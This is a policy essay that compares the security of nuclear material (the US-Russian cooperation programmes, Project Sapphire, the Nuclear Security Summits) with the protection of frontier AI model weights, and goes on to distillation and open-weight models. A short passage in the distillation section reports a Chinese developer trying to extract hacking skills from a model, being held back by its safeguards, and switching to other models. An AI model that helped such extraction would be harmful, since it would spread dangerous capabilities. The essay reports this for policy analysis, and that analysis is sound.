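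The auditors' main objection was to how the department measured progress. The department counted a building as "secured" once it had received rapid upgrades, and 51 of the 175 buildings it counted still needed comprehensive ones. In 2001 the auditors had also found that the department had no system for checking whether the equipment kept working after installation. At one of the nine sites they visited, the gate to a building with nuclear material was open and unguarded.

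Nobody knows how many thefts the programme prevented. A team of experts judged that the new systems were reducing the risk at 22 of the 30 sites it had reviewed by September 2000, but the team relied mainly on documents and meetings with the people who had installed them. In an *Annual Report to Congress*, American intelligence agencies concluded that some smuggling from Russia had gone undetected, but they couldn't say how much. Still, seals, locked doors and a two-person rule very likely made some difference at a place like Luch, which joined the programme in 1995.

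### Flying the uranium out of Kazakhstan

The surest way to secure badly guarded nuclear material is to remove it. In 1993 Vitaly Mette, director of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan, offered to sell about 600 kg of HEU to Andy Weber, an American diplomat. RFE/RL reports that the uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine project that ended in 1981, and that Moscow had apparently forgotten about it. Weber and an engineer from Oak Ridge inspected and sampled the uranium in March 1994. The US government then arranged to buy it and fly it out in an operation code-named Project Sapphire.

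The *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a formerly secret American account, describes the work. Three C-5 cargo planes took a team of 31 to Kazakhstan in October. They found metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods made of a uranium-beryllium alloy, contaminated graphite and other residues. The stock weighed about 2,200 kg and contained about 600 kg of uranium-235, or 24 significant quantities. The technicians worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks to move the material from 1,032 assorted containers into 448 fit for transport. Bad weather and mechanical problems then delayed the planes. Two C-5s flew the uranium to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, refuelling in the air, and trucks took it to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee.

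The plant's records were unreliable. According to Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat*, the team removed more HEU than the plant had declared. It also found empty canisters with addresses in Tehran, though there is no public evidence that any of the uranium went there.

Project Sapphire was unusually easy politically. Kazakhstan had decided to give up nuclear weapons and had no use for the uranium, which was all at one plant. According to the Kazakh account in NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, Russia knew about the removal. After planes flew the uranium out, nobody had to maintain fences or pay guards to protect it in Kazakhstan.

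A small AI developer could do something similar by moving its weights to a well-protected host, deleting its own copies and using the model over a network. This would probably be cheaper than bringing its own security up to SL3, because the developer would have no weights left to guard. But the host couldn't be sure that nobody had copied the weights before the move.

### Why Russia let the Americans in

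The American and Russian governments both feared that terrorists would get a bomb, and Russia needed the money, but these motives weren't enough at first. The two governments agreed to cooperate in 1993, but Russia initially opened only a plant that made low-enriched fuel, which is useless for a bomb. The American law also favoured spending the money in the United States, so Russian institutes had little to gain.

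Scientists made faster progress. In April 1994 the Energy Department let its laboratories work directly with Russian ones. That June a delegation from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, signed six contracts with its Russian counterpart, Arzamas-16. Five were for the Russians to produce parts of a computerised system for controlling and accounting for nuclear material, and the sixth was for them to combine the parts into a demonstration for the heads of other Russian institutes.

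This arrangement made the Russian laboratory a paid supplier, and work could begin before the Americans had seen a real vault. In January 1995 the governments agreed to work together at five more sensitive sites, including Luch and Mayak.

### What wore the cooperation down

Russia never opened some of its most sensitive sites. In 2007 the programme still excluded two plants that made warheads and held hundreds of tonnes of weapon-usable material, so some of the largest stocks got the least help. American officials wanted to see what they were paying for, but Russian officials didn't want foreigners to learn how the plants worked. The Energy Department offered to accept less intrusive access there, but Russia said it wasn't interested.

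The United States and Russia also disagreed about liability. The CTR agreement shielded American officials and contractors from almost all claims for damage they might cause in Russia, and Russian officials came to resent this protection. A related programme to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities ended in 2003 because the two governments couldn't agree on liability.

The United States also had to decide who would maintain the equipment. Congress told the Energy Department to hand all maintenance to Russia by January 2013, then extended the deadline to 2018. By 2014 some of the cameras and monitors from the early years were obsolete. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), which reviewed the programme after it had ended, found that the 25 Russian sites had become better at maintaining their systems, with about half as many low ratings as in 2010 and 50% more high ones,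 though many still had some low ratings.

By 2012 Russia had grown richer and no longer wanted to look like a country that needed aid. That October it announced that it wouldn't renew the CTR agreement on the old terms. The agreement expired in June 2013, but a narrower arrangement let the work on nuclear material continue. In December 2014, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States had responded with sanctions, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation. Congress has also largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia since fiscal year 2015. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so by 2020.

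The break left some work unfinished. At one site, several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors were still incomplete. At another, Russia ended cooperation before signing a $1 million contract to move the guards' building so that the guards could respond faster. The Americans could also no longer see how the sites were protected. Experts told the auditors that Russia was probably still guarding against outsiders but was unlikely to be doing enough about insiders. The auditors couldn't check this because Russia refused to let them interview its officials.

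The programme probably did most of its good in the first decade, when Russian security was weakest and the simplest fixes had not yet been made. Russia allowed access only while it needed the money, so any similar programme should do the most urgent work early and make sure the recipient can maintain the improvements without help.

### Helping weaker developers and allies

The obvious objection to a similar programme for model weights is that the companies holding them are rich. Russia couldn't pay its weapons scientists in 1994, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring well-paid counter-espionage staff. A subsidy could also encourage companies to delay spending their own money on security.

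This is a good argument against paying for ordinary security at the largest companies, but it doesn't apply to everything they need. They can't buy classified warnings about foreign spies, or tamper-proof hardware that nobody sells yet. A government could supply the warnings and help pay for research on the hardware. It might also subsidise controls that protect the public but aren't worth the cost to the company.

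Other holders have less money. A small developer might train a model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology, without earning much from it. An allied country might host a frontier company's weights in a data centre but have too few specialists to supervise the site. Help could be limited to holders like these, who would pay part of the cost.

The Energy Department's two phases would suit such a programme. In the first six months, visiting specialists could help a developer introduce hardware login keys, require a second person's approval for access, block outbound connections by default and search for forgotten copies of the weights. Isolated networks and special hardware would come later. The Energy Department called its buildings "secure" after the first phase, but this programme shouldn't say that of a developer.

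Upkeep would need more attention than it did in Russia, because a server can become unsafe overnight when somebody discovers a flaw in its software, while a concrete block still works after 20 years. A grant that paid for equipment but not for people to maintain it would be largely wasted.

Governments could also publish designs for egress monitors or software that detects copied weights, and developers could use these without letting a foreign specialist into the building. Attackers could study the designs too, so each developer would have to keep details such as passwords and alarm settings secret.

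### When a country will help a rival

Helping allies raises fewer problems than helping China, the United States' main competitor in AI. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States did and didn't share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, sharing depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Countries can share a simple technology through information alone, but for a complex one their engineers have to work closely together, and each side risks exposing something sensitive.

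Permissive action links (PALs), which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code, illustrate the difference. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s and discussed the idea publicly, partly hoping the Soviet Union would copy it. Early PALs were fairly simple locks, so Soviet engineers could design their own once they had the idea. American engineers built later versions deep into the warhead, so explaining how to install one could reveal how the warhead worked. When Chinese scientists showed interest in PALs in the 1990s, the US government declined to share the technology.

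American and Chinese scientists worked together on protecting nuclear material. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the contacts back to 1964, when the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia and a future Los Alamos scientist were junior researchers together in Copenhagen. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 and later arranged for its former director, Harold Agnew, to see China's nuclear test site. Hecker says the cooperation helped China build a modern nuclear regulator and improve the security of its material. He rejects the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through "grand theft" of American secrets.

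Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he is partly defending his own work. His account also contains some evidence for the sceptics, since it describes a friendly visit that produced useful intelligence. Agnew's hosts at the test site let him take home samples of drilled rock. American specialists wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves, which would help them interpret Chinese nuclear tests from a distance.

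In 1999 a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the two countries' laboratories stopped working together. Cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement again, according to NTI (2026), though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

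### What the United States and China could share

Jason Matheny, a former White House official whom Klyman and Piliero quote, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that each country would want its competitors to use. The closest candidate for weights is encryption that lets only approved chips run the model. That idea is already public, as the idea of permissive action links was in the 1960s. A working design would be much harder to share, because it would involve advanced chips that the United States doesn't want China to have.

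Applying Ding's distinction to weight security gives a rough order of difficulty:

| Form of help | What the helper might reveal | Prospects between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| General advice on approvals, egress limits and vetting | Very little, since companies have published much of it | Good |
| Warnings about criminal gangs or stolen models | What its intelligence services can see | Fair, case by case |
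| Designs for tamper-proof hardware | Chip technology and how its own weights are protected | Poor |
| Visits by engineers to working data centres | Network layouts, research methods and possible ways in | Very poor |

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on PALs and favours the less technical end of this range. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead, because technical help could also advance China's AI capabilities.

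Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe the risks in more detail in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, can also make the model more useful. Tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge about biological or nuclear weapons could leak that knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues find research on verification and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation.

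Helping a rival secure its model weights poses little of the first of these risks, because better security doesn't make a model more capable. The risk of leaks is high if the help involves details of a working system. The Los Alamos contracts suggest one way to reduce that risk. American and Chinese engineers could each protect a dummy file on a demonstration cluster built only from equipment that both countries can already buy, then compare results without seeing each other's real systems.

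China would probably not install American security equipment around its best models, because the equipment might contain a backdoor. Russia had similar concerns about foreign equipment, and one U.S. Energy Department project helped it certify security hardware and software for its own sites. Rivals would probably do better to share written specifications and let each country build and test its own equipment.

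### When each side wants to steal from the other

The hardest objection to helping a rival secure its model weights is that each government would be helping to shut out its own spies. The Russian programme offers no good parallel, because the United States had plenty of plutonium and HEU and lost nothing when Russia locked up its own. An American intelligence agency, however, might want to copy an unreleased Chinese model to find out what it can do, and Chinese agencies have at least as much reason to want American models. American accusations that Chinese companies distil American models have reduced trust further.

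One reply is that the measures easiest to share are aimed at criminals. If Chinese developers reached SL3, gangs and terrorists would find it much harder to steal their weights, but the most capable American agencies could probably still get in. The United States would therefore give up little intelligence and gain some protection against a theft that could harm both countries. The same would be true for China if it helped an American company.

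This reply works less well at SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop state spies. Rivals have little reason to help each other reach those levels unless they have agreed to limit AI development and need secure weights to verify the agreement. In that case, each country might give up a chance to spy on the other in exchange for being able to verify that the other is complying.

China also has little reason to want such help while its developers publish many of their best models. Having contacts in place would still be useful in case that changes. RAND points out that exchanges between experts can make later cooperation possible, as Yang's did.

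Warnings are probably the best place to start. If American officials learned that a criminal group had stolen an unpublished Chinese model, they would want China to know, because China could identify the model and explain what it can do. A warning requires no visit to a data centre, no liability agreement and no equipment to maintain, so it avoids most of the problems that gradually weakened the work in Russia. It might still reveal how the Americans had found out, so officials would sometimes keep quiet.

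## Leaders' meetings and voluntary pledges: the Nuclear Security Summits

Closing a reactor or shipping its fuel abroad usually requires a decision near the top of government. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, US President Barack Obama called for securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit on the subject. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Countries made voluntary pledges rather than negotiating a treaty, and at the next summit they reported whether they had kept them.

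### House gifts and gift baskets

*Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) reports that 47 countries attended the first meeting, 38 of them represented by a head of state or government. Ten-minute speeches from every country would have taken about eight hours, so senior officials known as sherpas settled most of the substance beforehand.

The organisers kept the subject narrow and left disarmament to other forums. Young notes that the 2010 agenda also omitted a proposed treaty to end production of bomb material, and that including it might have kept Pakistan away. Later summits added radioactive sources of the kind hospitals use.

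Each summit issued a communiqué, which contained many caveats because every country had to accept it. The more useful results were "house gifts", which were pledges by single countries, and "gift baskets", which were pledges by groups of countries that wanted to go further than the rest. In one 2014 gift basket, 35 countries promised to put the IAEA's security recommendations into their national rules and to invite peer reviews. China and India joined it in 2016.

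Tobey, who ran American nuclear non-proliferation programmes from 2006 to 2009, thinks voluntary pledges suited nuclear security. A country that guards its plutonium better is safer whatever its neighbours do, and the cost is small compared with the rest of its nuclear budget. Cutting carbon emissions or arsenals is different, because a country that does so alone may lose out to those that don't.

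There was no agreed definition of a pledge. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits, over three-quarters of them carried out. *The Nuclear Security Summits* by Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018) counts more than 935 across all four. Both totals count a training course the same as the removal of enough uranium for several bombs.

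A high completion rate also proves little when countries choose their own tasks. The US-Korea Institute (2012) found that countries had completed about 80% of the 2010 pledges by February 2012, but they had finished some of those pledges before the first summit.

### How much the summits caused

A better test is whether work that began long before 2009 sped up afterwards. The table draws on Tobey, the White House, *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016), and *About NSS* on the Nuclear Security Summit website.

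| | Before the summits | During the summit years |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that gave up all their weapon-usable material | 13 (from 1991) | 17 |
| HEU and plutonium removed with American help | About 2 tonnes in 13 years | 1.6 tonnes in 2009–2013, then about 140 kg a year in 2014 and 2015 |
| Reactors that stopped using HEU | 52 converted (from 1978) | 24 reactors and isotope plants converted or shut |
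| Ratifications of the 2005 Amendment | About 20 | Over 80 |

Removals roughly doubled, from about 150 kg a year to more than 300, and countries cleared out their stocks about three times as fast. According to Tobey, many removals and reactor conversions had been planned before the first summit but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. The approvals came through because leaders wanted something to announce. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Materials* adds that many leaders also wanted good relations with Obama, who was unusually popular abroad.

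The summits mostly seem to have accelerated existing projects, which can matter a great deal. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up enough highly enriched uranium for four bombs and finished shipping it out in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. A slower schedule might have left the uranium in a country at war.

Some official totals overstate what the summits achieved. *NSS At A Glance*, a summary of the summits' results, lists about 138 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium eliminated since 2009. That uranium was eliminated under a purchase agreement signed in 1993, and it is 36 times the 3.8 tonnes removed from or disposed of in other foreign countries. Even the 3.8 tonnes appears to include 1.35 tonnes that Britain and Japan diluted themselves. Bunn and colleagues think the two countries probably did this much earlier and without American support.

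The slowdown after 2016 is weaker evidence for the summits than it looks, because progress had already slowed while leaders were still meeting. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that only two countries have given up their weapon-usable material since 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *As Final Head-of-State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches, Nunn and NTI Warn* counted seven countries that did so in the two years before its 2014 index, but only one in the next two years. The easy cases were running out. The three countries that Bunn and colleagues list for 2015 had less than 10 kg of HEU between them.

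### The material nobody discussed

The world holds roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapon-usable material, so 3.8 tonnes is about 0.2% of it. Most of the rest is in military stocks, which the summits barely addressed. Countries with nuclear weapons didn't want outsiders discussing their arsenals, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues add that the other countries never worked out exactly what they wanted to be told.

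Bunn and colleagues measure progress by the number of sites, which is a good answer to the 0.2% figure. A building with 100 tonnes of material is about as risky as one with 10, since thieves couldn't carry away even the smaller amount. Clearing a site removes a place where guards can make mistakes and a group of insiders.

By that measure, the summits did well at research reactors and poorly at the plants that process material in bulk. Nearly all confirmed thefts of HEU and plutonium involved material such as powders, apparently from bulk plants like Luch. Yet Bunn and colleagues found no programme to reduce the number of these plants, though several closed for other reasons.

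Pledges also didn't guarantee good security at home. The Stanley Foundation points out that the Y-12 break-in came four months after the Seoul summit, at a site that Americans had held up as a model.

### After the leaders stopped coming

Russia did not attend the last summit, in 2016, although it held more weapon-usable material than any country that did. Leaders and representatives of 52 other countries came, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*. The participants produced action plans for five bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, and set up a contact group of senior officials to continue the work.

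This worked badly. The contact group went dormant during the pandemic. Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, wrote in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had pledged, and that Russia was trying to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits. Another of the five bodies, an 89-member US-Russian initiative against nuclear terrorism, paused after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its replacement has 63 members and does not include Russia, China or India, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026).

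The same organisation publishes the main independent measure of the trend. Its index covers the 22 countries that hold at least a kilogram of weapon-usable material and scores them on their stocks, security rules, international commitments, ability to carry out those commitments, and risks such as corruption and war. In the 2023 edition, the median score fell for the first time, by 2.5 points.

The latest edition, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), describes a "dramatic deterioration" in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the weapon-usable material. Russia lost points mainly for suspending cooperation and making more of it. The American score fell more than any other country's in the index's history, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost some of its independence. Twelve other countries are still making progress.

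The index relies on public information, so it measures laws and promises better than whether guards would stop a thief. The American score suggests that the government would be slower to find out if a vault had become easier to steal from, though it doesn't show that any has.

### What AI companies promised in Seoul

The AI summits also began with a fairly narrow subject. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models. The signatories included China and the United States. Before the meeting, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they protected model weights.

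In May 2024, at the second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights, and to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

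The pledge to protect model weights specifies no number, date or security level, so a company could arguably meet it by hiring one more guard. Japan's pledge at The Hague was much easier to check. Japan promised to remove all the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium from one research facility, and in 2016 it shipped out more than 500 kg.

Governments don't appear to publish regular progress reports on the Seoul commitments, so outsiders have had to track progress themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025. For weight security, the closest assessment covers a very similar promise that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards. In it, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies in 2025 on what they had disclosed. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored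 zero.

Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, because a company that guarded its weights well and told nobody would score the same as one that did nothing. But a voluntary pledge puts little pressure on companies if outsiders can't tell whether they have kept it.

Later AI summits moved away from the subject. Topics at the Paris meeting included jobs, energy use and access to AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. In New Delhi in February 2026, companies made new pledges about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 returns to security, but progress on a "common responsibility" would be hard to report. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found a similar pattern in the wider diplomacy of 2025, where many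 discussions were still about terminology and key concerns.

### Pledges worth collecting

Tobey's argument for acting alone is weaker for AI companies, because they compete on speed. Gift baskets are the natural remedy, because if the five or six leading developers promised the same measure by the same date, none would lose much ground to the others.

Private firms hold most frontier weights, so governments would also need those firms to attend an AI summit. The nuclear summits' organisers wanted leaders to accept a responsibility for security that they couldn't delegate, a principle the organisers borrowed from the chief executives of companies that hold nuclear material. An AI summit could ask chief executives to make their companies' pledges in person.

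Each pledge should have a result that somebody else can check:

| Pledge | Who would make it | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each unreleased frontier model at no more than three sites | Developers, jointly | An inspector compares the company's register with its storage |
| Halve the number of people and accounts with standing access to weights | Single developers | An auditor counts before and after |
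| Let a government-chosen team try to steal a dummy file every year | Developers, jointly | The government confirms that the test took place and sees the result |
| Refuse to run weights that their developer has reported stolen | Cloud companies, jointly | A tester uploads a marked dummy model |
| Require SL3 for frontier models in government contracts | Groups of governments | Anyone can read the contract rules |
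| Invite a foreign peer review by a set date | Single governments | The visit happens or it doesn't |

The figures are only starting points, and companies could report some results in confidence. A company with three sites, for instance, could publish that number but shouldn't publish the addresses.

Two years between meetings would be too long for AI. Officials could collect progress reports every six months and bring in leaders once a year, or only when a pledge needs their approval. They should also set up a successor body before the leaders lose interest. Belgium's sherpa, who attended all four nuclear summits with four different Belgian leaders, told an interviewer that "the drive goes".

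### Fewer places for the most dangerous weights

The first pledge in the table is the counterpart of HEU minimisation. Counting sites instead of kilograms makes even more sense for weights, because a thief needs only one copy. If each site has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year is 2% with one site, nearly 10% with five and about 33% with 20.

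Real sites aren't independent, because a developer often runs the same software at all of them and gives the same engineers access to every site. An attacker who breaks into the central system may therefore be able to reach every copy, and cutting 20 sites to three would do little against that attack. It would help more against a bribed technician, a careless landlord or a government that sends agents into a data centre on its own territory, and it would let the company concentrate its security budget on three buildings.

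Clearing a site is less permanent for weights than for uranium. Bunn and colleagues value removal partly because the material stays gone, but an engineer could copy a model back to a cleared data centre in under half an hour. A single announcement that a site was empty would therefore give little assurance, and a pledge would have to set a continuing limit, with checks.

A second measure could be based on reactor conversion, in which engineers redesigned the fuel so that research reactors could keep doing most of their work with uranium enriched to below 20%. An AI company could put a smaller model, or one with little knowledge of biological weapons, in most of its data centres and send only the hardest requests to the few that held the full model. Conversion took decades, partly because some reactors needed fuel that didn't yet exist. A smaller model may be worse at work that customers pay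 for, and the company would have to test whether it was less dangerous.

### Serving customers from a few sites

AI companies spread their models over many data centres for several reasons, and some are better than others.

Speed is a fairly weak one for most uses. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to make a round trip through 6,000 km of optical fibre, roughly the distance between London and Virginia. A 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second takes 10 seconds, so the distance adds less than 1%. Live voice conversation is more sensitive to delay, but a smaller local model could often handle it.

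Capacity is a much better reason. Suppose a chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts and the chip produces 500 tokens a second. A one-gigawatt campus, which is among the largest, could power 500,000 chips and serve 5 million people at once at 50 tokens a second each. A few such campuses might be enough for a popular chatbot, but not if every customer also had a dozen AI agents working all day. Developers that are short of chips rent them wherever they can, and under a strict limit of three sites such a company would lose a lot of business.

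Customers and governments also want copies of the weights nearby. A European bank may have to keep its data in Europe, and a hospital needs its service to keep running when a campus in Texas loses power. Some governments will want a frontier model on their own soil for independence. The nuclear summits faced a similar problem in 2016, when an attempt to formally declare regions free of HEU failed because some countries wanted to keep the option of using it, for example in naval reactors.

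A single limit for all weights would therefore fail. A company's unreleased models are the best place to begin, since they have no customers and may be its most capable. Researchers can work on them remotely. The company would still need enough chips at the chosen sites for training and testing, and at least one backup, which it could keep encrypted and offline.

For a released model, a developer could pledge a minimum level of security for each copy instead of a maximum number of copies. It would put full copies only in data centres that met a given level, such as SL3, and serve everyone else over the network. The cost of meeting that level might also reduce the number of copies without anyone ordering it. After 2001 the US government made it much more expensive to guard weapon-usable nuclear material, and according to Bunn and colleagues, many American sites got rid of theirs to avoid the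 cost.

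## Getting the capability without stealing the weights: distillation, open release and independent training

Guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium keeps terrorists from getting a bomb only because these materials, unlike the physics of a bomb, are so hard to get any other way. If anyone could buy the same material six months from now, a government would still have some reason to guard its own stock, but would be unlikely to spend as much doing so.

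Even for nuclear weapons, the scarcity of material has been a much more effective barrier to terrorists than to governments. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* recounts that after the Second World War, President Truman and many of his aides thought the Soviets would need decades to build one. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, though they needed years and large plants to make the material, and no non-state group has built one.

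An AI developer can match a frontier model without obtaining its weights by training on the model's answers, downloading a comparable model that someone has published, or building one independently.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a developer distilling a language model usually sends the teacher many questions and uses the answers as training examples. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and once sat on OpenAI's board. She notes that big companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in violation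 of its terms of service.

A fairly small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

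On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). In a joint advisory described in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot alone drew on 18 American models. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies also think the Chinese government is "likely" aware of this.

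The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
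| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

In February, Anthropic had reported just over 16 million exchanges by three companies, so Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times that total. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The totals also depend on Anthropic correctly identifying who was behind thousands of fake accounts, and outsiders can't check those attributions.

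An egress limit doesn't prevent this. Suppose each of Alibaba's exchanges carried 2,000 tokens of answers, at about four bytes per token. The total would be 1.2 terabytes, nearly the size of the published Kimi K3 file, but over three months it would leave at only about 150 kilobytes per second, mixed in with the answers to honest customers. Selling a model's answers gives the customer some of the model's capability, unlike selling a reactor's electricity, which gives the customer no plutonium.

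Anthropic looks for networks of fake accounts, asks suspicious users to verify their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning so that the transcripts are less useful for training. But the surest defence is not to sell access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Withholding a model, however, makes theft more attractive.

One company's precautions also help less if a competitor is careless. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, got poor results because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

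### How much of the catching up it explains

If distillation explained nearly all of China's progress, Chinese developers would have little reason to steal weights. AsiaOne reports that a US official told Reuters the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. China's commerce ministry denies the American charges in a statement published by CSET. It says that they lack evidence, that some Chinese models already lead the world, and that Chinese releases follow American ones very quickly.

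Moonshot's latest model is a rough test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation. The company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, after Anthropic had tightened its defences, and the model was still considerably better than Kimi K3. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats this as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own changes to the model's design. But the company could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it had collected before the defences improved, and by Anthropic's count it had many.

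The gap in spending on computing power gives some support to the American view. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with so much less computing power would struggle to stay within months of the leaders without some shortcut. But published research and good engineers are also shortcuts, so we can't infer from the gap how much distillation contributed.

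Toner thinks distillation helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, and this seems the most reasonable reading of the public evidence. She also stresses that nobody can use it to steal a whole model. The student's developer still needs a decent starting model, chips, and its own training runs. A thief with the weights immediately gets all of the teacher's abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about.

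Still, a partial copy can be dangerous. Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the teacher's answers it trains on barely touch on those subjects. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the finding is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any task.

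### Downloading an equal

Someone who wants a strong model can wait for a developer to publish one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the wait by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

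The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It has grown since then because time has passed, but the 64-day figure is more useful to a company deciding how long to guard a model. About two months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, anyone could download a model that scored as well. Claude Fable 5.2, which scores higher, still had no open-weight equal in early December.

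The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that one of those models, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

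General benchmark scores probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions. Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, and companies may reach the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

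These gaps depend partly on whether developers choose to publish, and governments can influence that choice. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It therefore wouldn't affect the release of Kimi K3, which can't be undone anyway, and it seems designed to let most open releases continue. But if Beijing began to refuse licences for the strongest models, open-weight models could take much longer to match closed ones, and closed weights would be worth guarding for longer.

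### Building one independently

A competitor can also train its own model, using methods it has stolen, read about or rediscovered. Toner notes that a valuable training method may fit in a single sentence, and researchers carry many such methods from one employer to the next. She also gives examples of theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how its technology worked. A former Google employee, Linwei Ding, was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. None of these thefts involved weights, so even perfect weight security would not have prevented them.

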